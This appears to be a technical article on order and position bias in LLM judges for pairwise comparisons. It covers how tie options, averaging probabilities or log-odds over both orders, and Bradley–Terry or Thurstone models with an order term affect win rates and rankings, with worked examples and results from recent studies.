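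The colour preferences that Yin and colleagues describe as small are larger than they look, because strong order effects partly mask them. GPT-4o-mini chose gentle coral over buttercream yellow 56% of the time, and chose whichever colour came first 89% of the time. These figures imply that it chose coral about 95% of the time when coral came first and 17% when coral came second. Averaging the log-odds gives a d of about 0.7, equivalent to a 66% preference without the order effect. The estimate is rough because the 89% comes from only 100 comparisons.

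For the same reason, the four pairs without a significant preference are not good evidence of indifference. In the best tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 98% of the time, so neither colour could win much more than half the comparisons, whatever the model preferred. Even if a judge uses position only to break real ties, this is harmless only when each option comes first equally often. If a benchmark always shows one system's answers first, the judge will award every tie to the same system.

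Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found a similar effect of temperature on questions with known correct answers. They collected verdicts in groups of four, two with the answers in each order. At lower temperatures, Qwen3.6-27B's verdicts were more repeatable but also split two against two more often. In their mathematical model, a judge that favours the correct answer can still split this way if its verdicts also depend on position, so a split is a poor sign that the answers are equal.

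### Why forced choices cannot reveal ties

Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot show how often a judge finds two items tied. Suppose that a judge who must choose picks A over B with probability q. For any tie probability u from 0 up to, but not including, 1, let

P(tie) = u, P(A) = (1 − u)q, P(B) = (1 − u)(1 − q)

The share of A among the decided cases is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), which equals q for every u. If q is 0.6, the probabilities of A, a tie and B could be 60%, 0% and 40%, or 6%, 90% and 4%, and forced choices cannot distinguish these cases no matter how many are collected.

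This proof assumes that ties drop out of the data. Zhang and colleagues also consider a judge that guesses, choosing A in a fraction a of ties, so that q = P(A) + a · P(tie). The tie rate is still unknown. In the worked example, the observer chose the first of two equal stimuli 66% of the time overall and 80% of the time when guessing. Even someone who knew the 80% figure could conclude only that the tie rate was between 0% and 82%.

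Zhang and colleagues confirmed the problem with 1,000 simulated comparisons. Their estimate of the tie probability stayed about 10 percentage points too low when they recorded each tie as a random choice of A or B, and the error disappeared when they recorded ties as ties.

The gap between an answer's win rates in the two orders is a lower limit on the undecided share (the tie rate), but only if guessing causes the whole order effect. For a lead of 1 in the worked example, the gap is about 25 points and the undecided share is 42%. A constant order shift could produce the same gap without any ties.

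### How judges use a tie option

Many judge prompts already allow a tie, but judges differ widely in how often they call one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100, then compared them in pairs with ties allowed. The separate scores were equal on 3,662 pairs in which one response was better by the study's reference standard. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. It was therefore usually right not to call a tie, but these pairs do not show what it does when neither response is better.

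People use ties more often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with many votes, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where an AI judge would be most likely to guess.

Some judges call too many ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared texts that differed in their relevance to a search query. They called a tie in about 24% to more than 45% of comparisons, depending on the model, and did so more often when the difference was harder to detect. When they chose a winner, every model was right more than 85% of the time. The models may have been uncertain in some of the comparisons they called ties, but the texts did differ in relevance, and the verdicts didn't record that.

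The prompt also affects how many ties a judge calls. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favour answers with citations. Under a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of pairs, although the two versions had the same content. They then tried stricter prompts that told judges to ignore citations and, at the strictest level, required ties. These prompts suppressed the preference, and the judges still chose a correct answer over an incorrect one at least 93% of the time.

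But stricter prompts also turned smaller differences in quality into ties. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of correct answers. In each pair, the answer that included citations also omitted or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the pairs. The judges began to call such pairs ties before the prompt reached its strictest level.

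A tie is correct when two answers are equivalent, and it is reasonable when people are also unsure which is better, but it loses information when people agree that one is better. Zhao and colleagues recovered 96.5% to 100% of the lost preferences by using one call to remove the citation style and a second to compare the answers. They didn't test prompts meant to reduce order effects, but telling a judge to call a tie whenever position might influence it could lose preferences in a similar way.

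### What a tie option can remove

A tie option removes the part of the order effect that comes from guessing, provided the judge uses it when undecided. It does not correct lopsided boundaries. If the boundaries are at −1.5 and 0.5 instead of −1 and 1, the observer will call the first of two equal stimuli greater 36% of the time and the second greater 14% of the time, and will be undecided on the rest. Moving both boundaries by the same amount is equivalent to adding a constant to D, so a constant order shift remains after the guessing is removed.

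Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how large the remaining effect can be. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used allowed ties, but the model still chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs. Their statistical model gives the three possible verdicts these weights:

first : tie : second = exp(θ + β) : exp(τ) : exp(−θ − β)

Here θ is the advantage of the first-shown answer, τ is the tendency to call a tie, and β is the position term, equal to half of b. Suppose two answers are equal and τ is 1. If β is zero, the judge would call a tie 58% of the time and choose each answer 21% of the time. With the β of −2.35 that Zhang and colleagues estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge would call a tie 20% of the time and choose the second answer 79% of the time. A strong order shift therefore makes ties less common, so a judge that rarely calls ties is not necessarily good at telling answers apart.

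When Usami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B pairs of equally good answers, it also chose by position nearly every time, although it could have called a tie. A tie option would not reliably correct unequal weights either, because the judge might call ties when both answers were near its reference level but still choose by position when both were much better or much worse.

A developer could check for lopsided boundaries by giving the judge pairs of equally good answers and allowing ties. If the boundaries are symmetric at that level of quality, the judge will choose the first and second answers equally often when it does not call a tie.

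The developer must also decide how to count ties. For a lead of 1 in the worked example, the leading stimulus wins 50% of the time, loses 8% and ties 42%. Dropping the ties gives it a win rate of 86%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 71%. Averaging the forced choices over both orders also gives 71%, however strongly the observer's guesses favour one position. Averaging therefore removes an order effect caused only by guessing, but with a constant order shift the average would still depend on b.

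## What judging in both orders removes and what it leaves

Judging each pair in both orders can remove a constant order shift or only hide it, depending on how a developer combines the two results. Some ways of combining them also distort a ranking by changing how much each pair counts.

### Five procedures

A developer can choose between five simple procedures:

- Judge each pair once, in a random order.
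- Judge it in both orders and average the two probabilities that a given answer wins.
- Judge it in both orders and average the two log-odds instead.
- Take a hard verdict in each order and call a disagreement a tie.
- Take a hard verdict in each order and discard the pair if the verdicts disagree.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tie rule first among its remedies for position bias.

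The table shows the result of each procedure for the earlier example of a judge that prefers one answer by d = 1, with an order shift of 0.5 or 2. With no order shift, the preferred answer would win 73.1% of the time. The last two rows assume that the judge always writes whichever letter is more probable.

| Procedure | Calls per pair | Result with b = 0.5 | Result with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | Preferred answer wins 72.0% of the time | Preferred answer wins 61.1% of the time |
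| Average the probabilities | 2 | 0.720 (log-odds 0.94) | 0.611 (log-odds 0.45) |
| Average the log-odds | 2 | Log-odds 1 | Log-odds 1 |
| Call a disagreement a tie | 2 | Win | Tie |
| Discard a disagreement | 2 | Win | No result |

Only averaging the log-odds gives the same result for both judges. Randomising the order gives the same result as averaging the probabilities in the long run, but the verdict on any single pair still depends heavily on which order was drawn. The tie rule turns the order shift b into a threshold, so pairs with a quality difference smaller than b become ties and all others become clear wins.

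The hard-verdict procedures behave differently if the judge samples its letter. With b = 2, the two verdicts on this pair would disagree 71% of the time. Counting each disagreement as half a win would give the preferred answer 61.1%, exactly the average of the probabilities. Discarding the disagreements would give it 88%, whatever the value of b. The odds that an answer wins in both orders, against losing in both, are

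e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

so b cancels, and halving the resulting log-odds gives d.

This works for one pair judged many times, but not for a collection of different pairs. With b = 2, the judge's two verdicts agree on 29% of pairs with d = 1 and on 73% of pairs with d = 3. Discarding the pairs on which they disagree leaves too large a share of lopsided pairs, which matters if the verdicts are used to train a reward model.

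### Why the winner survives but the margin shrinks

Averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds always pick the same winner. Let p₁ be the probability that an answer wins when it comes first and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second. The average probability is above 0.5 exactly when p₁ is greater than 1 − p₂. Log-odds rise with probability, and the log-odds of 1 − p₂ are minus the log-odds of p₂, so this happens exactly when the average log-odds are positive. This holds for any kind of order effect. If the order shift is constant, the average log-odds equal d, and both methods pick the answer that the judge really prefers.

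The margin is a different matter. With a constant order shift, the average probability corresponds to odds of

(e^d + C) / (e^(−d) + C), where C = (e^b + e^(−b)) / 2

With no order shift, C is 1 and the odds equal e^d, the correct value. Any order shift makes C larger, whichever position it favours. Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction moves it towards 1, so a larger C shrinks the apparent preference. The preference never reverses, because for positive d the top is always larger than the bottom. *DIAL* proves the same two results in a different way.

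*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for the shrinkage when the answers are nearly equal. Let D be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equal answers, minus the probability that it picks the second. Averaging the probabilities then multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². If the judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and averaging keeps only 36% of a small preference. It would keep 94% with b = 0.5, 42% with b = 2, and less than 4% with the shift of −4.7 estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries.

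### Shrinkage in real judges

Liu and colleagues checked their rule on 18 judges that had compared the answers of 45 language models to 990 questions. They measured each judge's sensitivity, which is how steeply its log-odds rise with the quality difference. They estimated the order shifts on one set of questions, then fitted the sensitivities on another, with and without a term for order. For the 15 judges with usable results, ignoring order lowered the fitted sensitivity by almost exactly the predicted factor. The observed and predicted factors had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale.

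Liu and colleagues also averaged the results from both orders. The median judge then kept 93% of the sensitivity it had in a model with an order term. By the same rule, a judge that keeps 93% picks the first of two equal answers about 63% of the time, close to the judge with b = 0.5 above. Shrinkage is therefore a minor problem for many judges, but it was severe for a few. Gemma-3n-E4B kept 71% and Llama-4-Scout only 54%.

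The median probably understates the problem, because it leaves out three judges whose ratios were zero or undefined. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgements when given the same two answers in both orders.

### When shrinkage changes a ranking

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones. With b = 2, it keeps 43% of a log-odds difference of 0.5, 53% of a difference of 2 and 68% of a difference of 4. A system that wins rarely but by a wide margin therefore gains on one that wins often but narrowly, which can change their ranking. If every preference shrank by the same proportion, rankings would usually stay the same.

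Suppose system A is better than system B by 3 on 30% of prompts and worse by 1 on the other 70%. The table shows A's win rate under each method. For the log-odds method, the developer averages the log-odds within each pair, converts each result back to a probability, and averages those probabilities over prompts.

| Method | Judge with no order shift | Judge with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 47% | 53% |
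| Average the log-odds within each pair | 47% | 47% |
| Hard verdicts, disagreement counts as half a win | 30% | 65% |
| Hard verdicts, disagreements discarded | 30% | 100% |

With an order shift, every method except the log-odds average puts the wrong system ahead. Hard verdicts are affected most because the shift removes all of B's narrow wins and none of A's wide ones. The ranking is wrong even though no single pair is decided in favor of the wrong answer.

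The averaged probabilities also no longer fit a single scale. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. With an order shift of b = 2, averaging the probabilities gives apparent differences of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05. In a Bradley–Terry model the first two would have to add up to the third, but they add up to 0.90. *DIAL* proves that this mismatch arises for almost any set of scores once a judge has an order shift and three answers have all been compared with one another. The proof does not imply a large error, and for small shifts the mismatch is slight.

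### What averaging log-odds cancels

Averaging the log-odds from both orders can remove an order shift even if its size varies from pair to pair. For any one pair, the two log-odds can be written as d + h and d − h, where h is half the gap between them, so their average is d for any h. An order shift that shrinks as the answers become less equal, as JEV's seems to, therefore also cancels.

Unequal weighting cancels too. In the earlier model of a judge with unequal weights, the log-odds for the first-shown answer are w₁q₁ − w₂q₂ + c. Let X and Y be answers with qualities x and y. The log-odds that X wins are

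X first: w₁x − w₂y + c

X second: w₂x − w₁y − c

and their average is

(w₁ + w₂)/2 × (x − y)

Judging in both orders removes the constant and the dependence on how good the two answers are overall. It leaves the quality difference multiplied by the average of the two weights.

The judge in the earlier example has weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and a constant of −2. When it compares answers of quality 7 and 6, the better one has log-odds of 1.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. For answers of quality 3 and 2, the log-odds are 0 and 2. Both pairs average 1, as they should, since both differ by one unit. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.72 for the good pair and 0.69 for the poor one, so the same difference in quality would seem slightly larger between good answers.

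Averaging the two orders still gives each answer a single score when the relationship between quality and log-odds is curved. If the judge converts the first answer's quality into log-odds by one curve and the second's by another, each answer's score is halfway between the two curves. Averaging fails to give each answer a single score only when the effect of one answer's quality depends on the quality of the other.

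The developer can also do this calculation when the judge has a tie option, by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities and ignoring the probability of a tie. In the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted, averaging these logarithms over both orders cancels the position term.

### Where averaging log-odds fails

The method needs probabilities that reflect how close the answers are, but written reasoning tends to push the probabilities to 0 or 1. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o's probabilities for ranking a pair had an average spread of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale where 0 and 1 are opposite verdicts.

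Log-odds magnify small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose an answer wins with probability 0.9999 when it comes first and 0.002 when it comes second. The log-odds are 9.21 and −6.21, and their average implies an 82% preference for that answer. If the software had reported the first probability as 0.999, the average would imply 59%. Averaging the probabilities themselves would give about 0.50 in both cases. A reported probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, which makes the average unusable.

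A developer can instead run the judge many times in each order and use the win rates. This recovers useful probabilities if the reasoning varies between runs, but an answer that wins all ten runs in one order again has infinite log-odds. A common fix is to add half a win and half a loss to the count in each order. Ten wins out of ten then become log-odds of about 3, so the result depends partly on the fix.

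Guessing causes a different problem, because it shifts the probability of a choice by a fixed amount, not the log-odds. Suppose the observer with an undecided zone compares two stimuli, one of which leads by 1. If the observer guesses each position equally often when undecided, they choose the leader 71% of the time in either order, which gives log-odds of 0.90. If they always guess "first", they choose the leader 92% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average probability across the two orders is still 71%, but the average log-odds are 1.23.

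The same two probabilities, 0.92 and 0.50, therefore imply a preference of 0.90 in log-odds if guessing caused the gap and 1.23 if a constant order shift did. Forced choices alone rarely show which explanation is right. The two estimates differ little when the order effect is moderate. For example, an observer who guesses "first" 80% of the time has average log-odds of 0.99, close to 0.90.

### Combining before or after choosing a winner

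The judgment-distribution study tested whether a developer should combine the two orders before or after picking a verdict. In its main example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, reasoned in writing and then chose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. It was tested on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A correct verdict scored one point and a tie half a point.

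Picking the most probable verdict in each order and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy. Averaging the two sets of probabilities and then picking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%. On MT-Bench, the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%. The change required no extra calls because both methods use the same two runs.

The gain from averaging the two orders' probabilities before picking a verdict comes from pairs on which the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Picking a verdict for each order first scores such a pair as a tie, worth half a point, and discards the judge's overall preference. Averaging first lets the more confident verdict win, and that verdict was usually right. If the whole gain on RewardBench came from these pairs, the averaged probabilities must have picked the right answer in at least 66% of them.

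Combining the two orders before picking a verdict helps only because picking a verdict discards the probabilities. When the researchers used the average position on the scale from each order instead of the most probable verdict, accuracy was 73.2% whether they combined the orders before or after taking the average. GPT-4o, which contradicted itself much less, gained only 0.3 to 1 percentage points from combining first.

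Forcing a winner also raised the squared error of the predictions for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because it turned uncertain judgments into definite verdicts. Keeping the average as a number lowered the error to between 0.207 and 0.222.

These results support averaging probabilities instead of using the tie rule, but they provide little evidence on whether averaging log-odds is better still. With two possible verdicts, the two averages always agree on the winner, so they would have the same accuracy. They differ in how large a margin they give the winner, which accuracy does not measure.

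*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found that the tie rule makes preferences less consistent across answers. It counted sets of three answers in which A beats B, and B beats or ties C, but A does not beat C. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning and had no tie option, turning contradictions into ties made 23.4% of sets inconsistent in this way. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced this to 4.0%.

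An order shift can cause these violations even if the judge's preferences are consistent. Suppose b = 2 and A, B and C have qualities of 2.5, 0 and 1. Under the tie rule, A beats B because they differ by more than 2, but C ties with both.

### The psychophysicists' warning

In 2009, the psychophysicists Rolf Ulrich and Dirk Vorberg advised researchers to fit a separate psychometric function to each presentation order, because pooling the two orders contaminates the difference limen. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana go further and call pooled data "uninterpretable" when there are order effects.

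The contamination is the same shrinkage that affects AI judges. Pooling two curves averages their probabilities at each stimulus level. If the curves are logistic, the formula for averaged odds gives exactly the pooled limen of 57 ms in the earlier example.

"Uninterpretable" is too strong for some uses. Pooling distorts the slope of the curve, which psychophysicists care about most. But a developer who only wants to know which of two answers a judge prefers needs the point where the curve crosses 50%, and a constant order shift doesn't move that point on the pooled curve. The warning applies fully to anyone who interprets the size of a win rate, compares win rates between judges or uses the averaged probabilities as training targets.

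Ulrich and Vorberg's advice is also easy to follow. They fit the two curves together, under the constraint that their average equals 50% when the stimuli are equal, and then average the two difference limens. A developer who judges every pair in both orders already has the data and only has to store the two results separately. The half-gap h then shows whether the order shift is constant. If h changes with the quality of the answers, the judge weights the positions unequally or relies on position mainly in close pairs.

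The constraint assumes that the stimuli differ only in the property the observer is judging. People see a vertical line as longer than a horizontal line of the same length, so the pooled curve for such lines doesn't cross 50% at equal length, however many balanced trials the experimenter runs. Two written answers always differ in more than quality. A judge that prefers long answers will prefer them in both orders, so no method of combining the orders will remove that preference.

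### Whether averaging can correct strong effects

Yin and colleagues conclude that averaging over both orders and randomising the order cannot reliably correct order effects. They argue that randomising only randomises which option benefits. When the effect is strong, averaging often gives both options the same score, because a model that always picks the first option picks each half the time.

This is right for hard verdicts at temperature 0, but it is not a general argument against averaging. Yin and colleagues themselves propose a form of averaging. Their repeated comparisons at a higher temperature estimate the average of the two probabilities, which favours the preferred option even when the order effect is strong.

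Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. For the judge with d = 1 and b = 2, the preferred answer wins 50% of the time at temperature 0 and 61% at 1. The win rate then falls to 60% at 2 and 55% at 5, because the extra randomness starts to weaken the effect of the preference too.

In the example Yin and colleagues use, averaging the two orders does not shrink the better option's margin. They imagine two options worth 5 and 5.1, a bonus of 0.2 for coming first, and random noise spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. The better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, an average of 62.5%, which is also how often it would win without the bonus. With evenly spread noise, the probability of winning rises in a straight line with the difference in value, so the gain in one order exactly offsets the loss in the other. The judges considered here follow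 a logistic curve, which bends, so averaging their probabilities does shrink the margin.

This also affects their suggestion to read the strength of a preference from its win rate, so that an 80% preference counts as stronger than a 60% one. GPT-4o-mini's order shifts were about 3.9 for the best colours and −0.8 for those in the third tier. A preference of d = 1.5 between two of the best colours would give a win rate of only 54%, while a preference of 0.5 in the third tier would give 61%, so the weaker preference would look stronger. Counting wins separately for each order and averaging the log-odds would avoid this mistake without any more queries.

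### The cost in calls

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, so a benchmark with 10,000 pairs needs 20,000 calls. Averaging log-odds takes no more calls than averaging probabilities. Discarding disagreements raises the number of calls per usable result above two. If the judge samples its verdicts, that number is about 3.5 for the example with b = 0.5 and about 7 for the one with b = 2.

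Randomising the order needs only one call per pair, but it can take more calls in total than judging in both orders when the aim is to detect a slight preference between two particular answers. A judge with b = 2 needs about 5.7 times as many sampled verdicts as a judge with no order shift if the order is random each time, but only 2.4 times as many if exactly half the verdicts come from each order. The even split removes the noise from chance differences in how often each order is used. On a benchmark with many prompts, the comparison is less clear, since the second call could go to a new prompt instead.

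A developer who needs only the winner can often skip the second call. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's data on interest-rate responses, when JEV gave its choice a probability above 0.85, as it did for 58% of pairs, changing the order almost never changed the verdict. Judging only the other pairs in both orders would take an average of 1.42 calls per pair instead of two, and would miss about one changed verdict in 27,367 pairs. The margins for pairs judged once would still be biased.

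The cost of judging in both orders depends on the price of each call as well as the number of calls. JEV is a typed decision model. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that these models cost 37 times less than the language-model judges of 2026, so two calls to one of them cost about a twentieth as much as one call to a language-model judge. All eight typed decision models in the study changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, so they need the second call. They give probabilities, which makes it easy to average the log-odds across the two orders.

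The five conventional judges from 2026 in the same study, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, hardly changed their verdicts when the order was swapped. For such judges, a second call on every pair may add little on similar material. Opus 4.6's reversals on flawed experiment designs suggest that harder or closer pairs could still need it, so a developer would have to test a sample of the actual pairs in both orders before deciding.

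## Thurstone and Bradley–Terry scaling with an order term

Averaging log-odds requires a usable probability for every pair in both orders, but developers often have only hard verdicts, sometimes in one order per pair. They convert these verdicts into ratings with a Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model. Such a model can estimate and subtract a constant order shift, but only if it includes an order term and the comparisons follow a suitable pattern.

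### Scaling without an order term

Suppose answers X and Y are equally good and the judge has an order shift of b = 1, so it picks whichever comes first 73.1% of the time. If X comes first in 80% of the comparisons, its win rate is

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

A plain Bradley–Terry model uses only the number of wins, so it gives X a lead of ln(0.639 / 0.361) = 0.57 in log-odds, although the true lead is zero. More comparisons only narrow the 95% confidence interval around this wrong figure, from about 0.44–0.70 after 1,000 comparisons to 0.56–0.58 after 100,000.

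If two equally good answers each came first equally often, the estimated lead would correctly be zero. But when the answers differ in quality, this balanced design still shrinks the estimated lead, as averaging the probabilities from the two orders does.

Real comparisons are sometimes unbalanced in presentation order. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) found that Claude-v1's answers appeared second far more often than first in their MT-Bench data, while LLaMA-13B's mostly appeared first.

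### Adding the term

Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to include order. Let x be 1 when answer i comes first and −1 when it comes second. Then

log-odds that i beats j = λᵢ − λⱼ + b·x

To fit the model, the analyst looks for the scores λ and the shift b that make the observed verdicts most probable. For a comparison with answer f first and answer s second, let y be 1 if f won and 0 if s won. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of all the verdicts together, is

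Σ [ y(λ_f − λ_s + b) − ln(1 + e^(λ_f − λ_s + b)) ]

Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst also fixes one score, or the average score, at zero. The model is then an ordinary logistic regression with b as the intercept. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes an intercept as the usual way to represent the advantage of playing at home in sport or playing white in chess.

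With 1,000 comparisons, the example above would produce roughly these counts:

| Order | Comparisons | Wins for X | Log-odds that X wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 800 | 585 | 1.00 |
| Y first | 200 | 54 | −0.99 |

The model sets the first log-odds equal to d + b and the second to d − b. The solution is d = 0.00 and b = 1.00, so the false lead disappears.

The 80–20 split still reduces precision. The standard error of the lead is 0.089, compared with 0.071 for 500 comparisons in each order. A developer who kept the split would need 56% more comparisons to match that precision.

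Thurstone's model takes the same correction:

P(first-shown answer wins) = Φ((μ_f − μ_s) / (σ√2) + b′)

For the counts above, this gives a lead of 0.00 and b′ = 0.61. Multiplying b′ by 1.7, the usual factor for converting between the two curves, gives about 1 again. This version is the psychophysicists' difference model with a shifted criterion, so it can represent a time-order error but not a Type B effect.

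The size of b also depends on whether the items being compared are single answers or whole AI systems. Leaderboards usually compare systems, and the quality gap between two systems' answers varies from prompt to prompt, which acts as extra noise. Suppose b = 2 for every pair of answers, and the quality difference between two systems that are equally good on average has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. The judge would pick the first answer about 78% of the time, so a model of whole systems would estimate b at about 1.2. The estimated quality gaps between systems shrink in roughly the same proportion, so the correction still works, but a b fitted to systems can't be compared with one fitted to answers.

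### Which comparisons reveal the order shift

An analyst can estimate b only if the design separates it from the scores. *DIAL* proves a rule for checking this, using loops of comparisons that start and end at the same item. Each step from one item to the next counts as +1 if the item being left came first in that comparison, and −1 if it came second. If at least one loop has a nonzero total, the data determine b. To put every item on one scale, the comparisons must also link all the items together.

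The rule works because the quality differences around a loop sum to zero, so summing the log-odds leaves only b times the loop's total.

| Design | Total for the loop | Does it determine b? |
|---|---|---|
| One pair in both orders | 2 | Yes |
| A before B, B before C, C before A | 3 | Yes |
| A before B, B before C, A before C | 1 | Yes |
| Every system before one fixed baseline | 0 | No |
| Each new version before the previous one | 0 | No |

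If A, B and C have scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 in the second design, and b = 0.4, then the first-shown item's log-odds are 1.4 for A against B, 0.9 for B against C and −1.1 for C against A. Their sum is 1.2, and dividing by 3 gives b = 0.4, even though no pair appeared in both orders.

Any loop with an odd number of comparisons is enough to estimate the order shift, whichever system comes first in each pair, because an odd number of ones and minus ones can't add up to zero. So a benchmark that compares all pairs of three or more systems can estimate the shift even if it always presents them in alphabetical order.

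If a fixed baseline always comes second, b can't be estimated, because the only loops go from a system to the baseline and back, for a total of 1 − 1 = 0. Every system's lead over the baseline is then too large by b, and more data collected in the same order can't correct it. The ranking of the other systems is unaffected, since b is added to each of them equally.

When a developer compares each new version of a model only with the previous one, the errors accumulate. Suppose b = 0.5, the new version always comes first, and ten updates bring no improvement. Each update would seem to add 0.5, so the last version would appear to lead the original by 5, which implies a win rate of 99%.

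Measuring an order effect with loops of three assumes that each item has one score, so a judge that really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would seem to have an order effect. Swapped pairs don't need this assumption because they measure the shift on the same two items.

Zhang and colleagues depend on swapped pairs entirely, because their model gives each pair its own preference θ instead of giving each answer a score. Their second proposition states that

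log-odds that A wins when A comes first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds that A wins when B comes first = 2θ − 2β

The sum divided by 4 is θ, and the difference divided by 4 is β. With only the first order, the data determine θ + β but not θ or β separately.

Their β is half of b. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, restates Davidson and Beaver's model with a parameter α that is twice b. A shift of b = 1 is therefore β = 0.5 in one paper and α = 2 in the other, so comparing the two directly would give an error of a factor of four.

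Even a design that passes the loop rule may not give a finite estimate. If a judge picks the first answer in every comparison, a larger b always fits better. The same is true of the score of an item that wins every comparison. A Bayesian prior or a penalty on large values keeps the estimates finite, but their size then depends partly on which prior or penalty is used.

### Why the same method fails for length

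Analysts often want to add similar terms for other biases, such as a preference for longer answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone cannot determine such a term when every answer has its own score. If longer answers win more often, they may be better, or the judge may favour length. Raising the scores of long answers and lowering the length term by a matching amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

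Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Moving the length term by up to 1 in either direction did not change how well the model could fit, even with 26 times as many comparisons. They could estimate the term only after writing a short and a long version of each answer and giving both versions one shared score.

Swapping the order works because it changes an answer's position without changing its quality. An experimenter can't vary length this way without rewriting the answer. Swapping also doesn't correct for the effect of length. When Xu and colleagues combined both orders by majority vote, they recovered 61% of the five best answers, the same as without the correction. A model that also corrected for length recovered 85%, but the experiment was designed so that length was unrelated to quality.

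### Order-averaged data

If an analyst averages each pair's two probabilities before fitting a plain Bradley–Terry model, the leads no longer add up across three answers, as the earlier example with b = 2 showed. *DIAL* proves that this happens because the averaged log-odds rise slowly with the true difference d near zero and faster when d is large. The leads would add up for every set of scores only if the averaged log-odds were proportional to d.

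The mismatch in that example was 0.15, and with b = 0.5 it would be only 0.02. Keeping the two orders as separate records and fitting b avoids the problem without any new comparisons.

### How well the term works

*DIAL* tested its model on 410,164 judgments from 21 judges. Eighteen of the judges had open weights, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4.1 nano. Each judge compared pairs of answers in both orders. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, which all include human preference labels. *DIAL* left out ties, which were about 7% of the judgments.

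One experiment imitated an unbalanced benchmark by taking the five judges whose verdicts changed most often with the order and keeping all their judgments in one order but only 5% in the other. Models without an order term then became much worse at predicting human preferences, while models with the term predicted them about as well as before on all three collections.

The order-aware models also held up when the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, whatever it was. On Chatbot Arena, the models stayed stable even as the share of swapped judgments fell to zero. This fits the loop rule, because the data covered 189 of the 190 possible pairs of systems and so contained many loops of three.

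Simulations can test estimates of b because the true value is known. With ten items, four judges and 20,000 comparisons, in which one item of each pair came first 75% of the time, the typical error in the estimate of b was 0.039. Assuming that b was zero gave an error of 0.68.

The researchers also let the order shift vary randomly between pairs, with a standard deviation of up to 1, while still fitting one b for each judge. The typical error in the average shift rose to 0.114, and the share of item pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 3%. A constant term can therefore tolerate a lot of random variation. However, this variation was unrelated to item quality, so the simulation did not test unequal weighting.

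Zhang and colleagues were less successful at recovering a known shift. They simulated two judges on 1,000 pairs, one with β = 0 and one with β = 2. Their method estimated 0.01 for the first and 1.40 for the second, and they describe these estimates as accurate. In terms of b, the second judge's shift was 4 and the estimate was 2.8. If forced to choose between two equal answers, a judge with the true shift would pick the first 98% of the time, while one with the estimated shift would pick it 94% of the time.

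The shortfall may have arisen because the method assumed that preferences cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1, while the simulation placed 80% of them near 2 or −2. Strong preferences keep a verdict the same in both orders even when the judge has a large order shift. If a method assumes weak preferences, those stable verdicts will lower its estimate of the shift. The estimated shift of −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries could be too small in magnitude for the same reason.

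### One term for each judge

Judges can lean in opposite directions, so a single b for a whole panel may describe none of them. Katoch and colleagues model the order shift as an average plus a deviation for each judge. On MT-Bench, the average was −0.165, a slight lean towards the second answer, and the deviations had a standard deviation of 0.337. If the deviations are normally distributed, about 31% of such judges would lean towards the first answer. The paper describes the pairwise comparisons as GPT-4's, so it is unclear which judges this spread covers.

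The paper calls the average lean significant but reports a 95% interval from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. A minus sign is probably missing, since an interval from −0.253 to −0.076 would be centred on the estimate.

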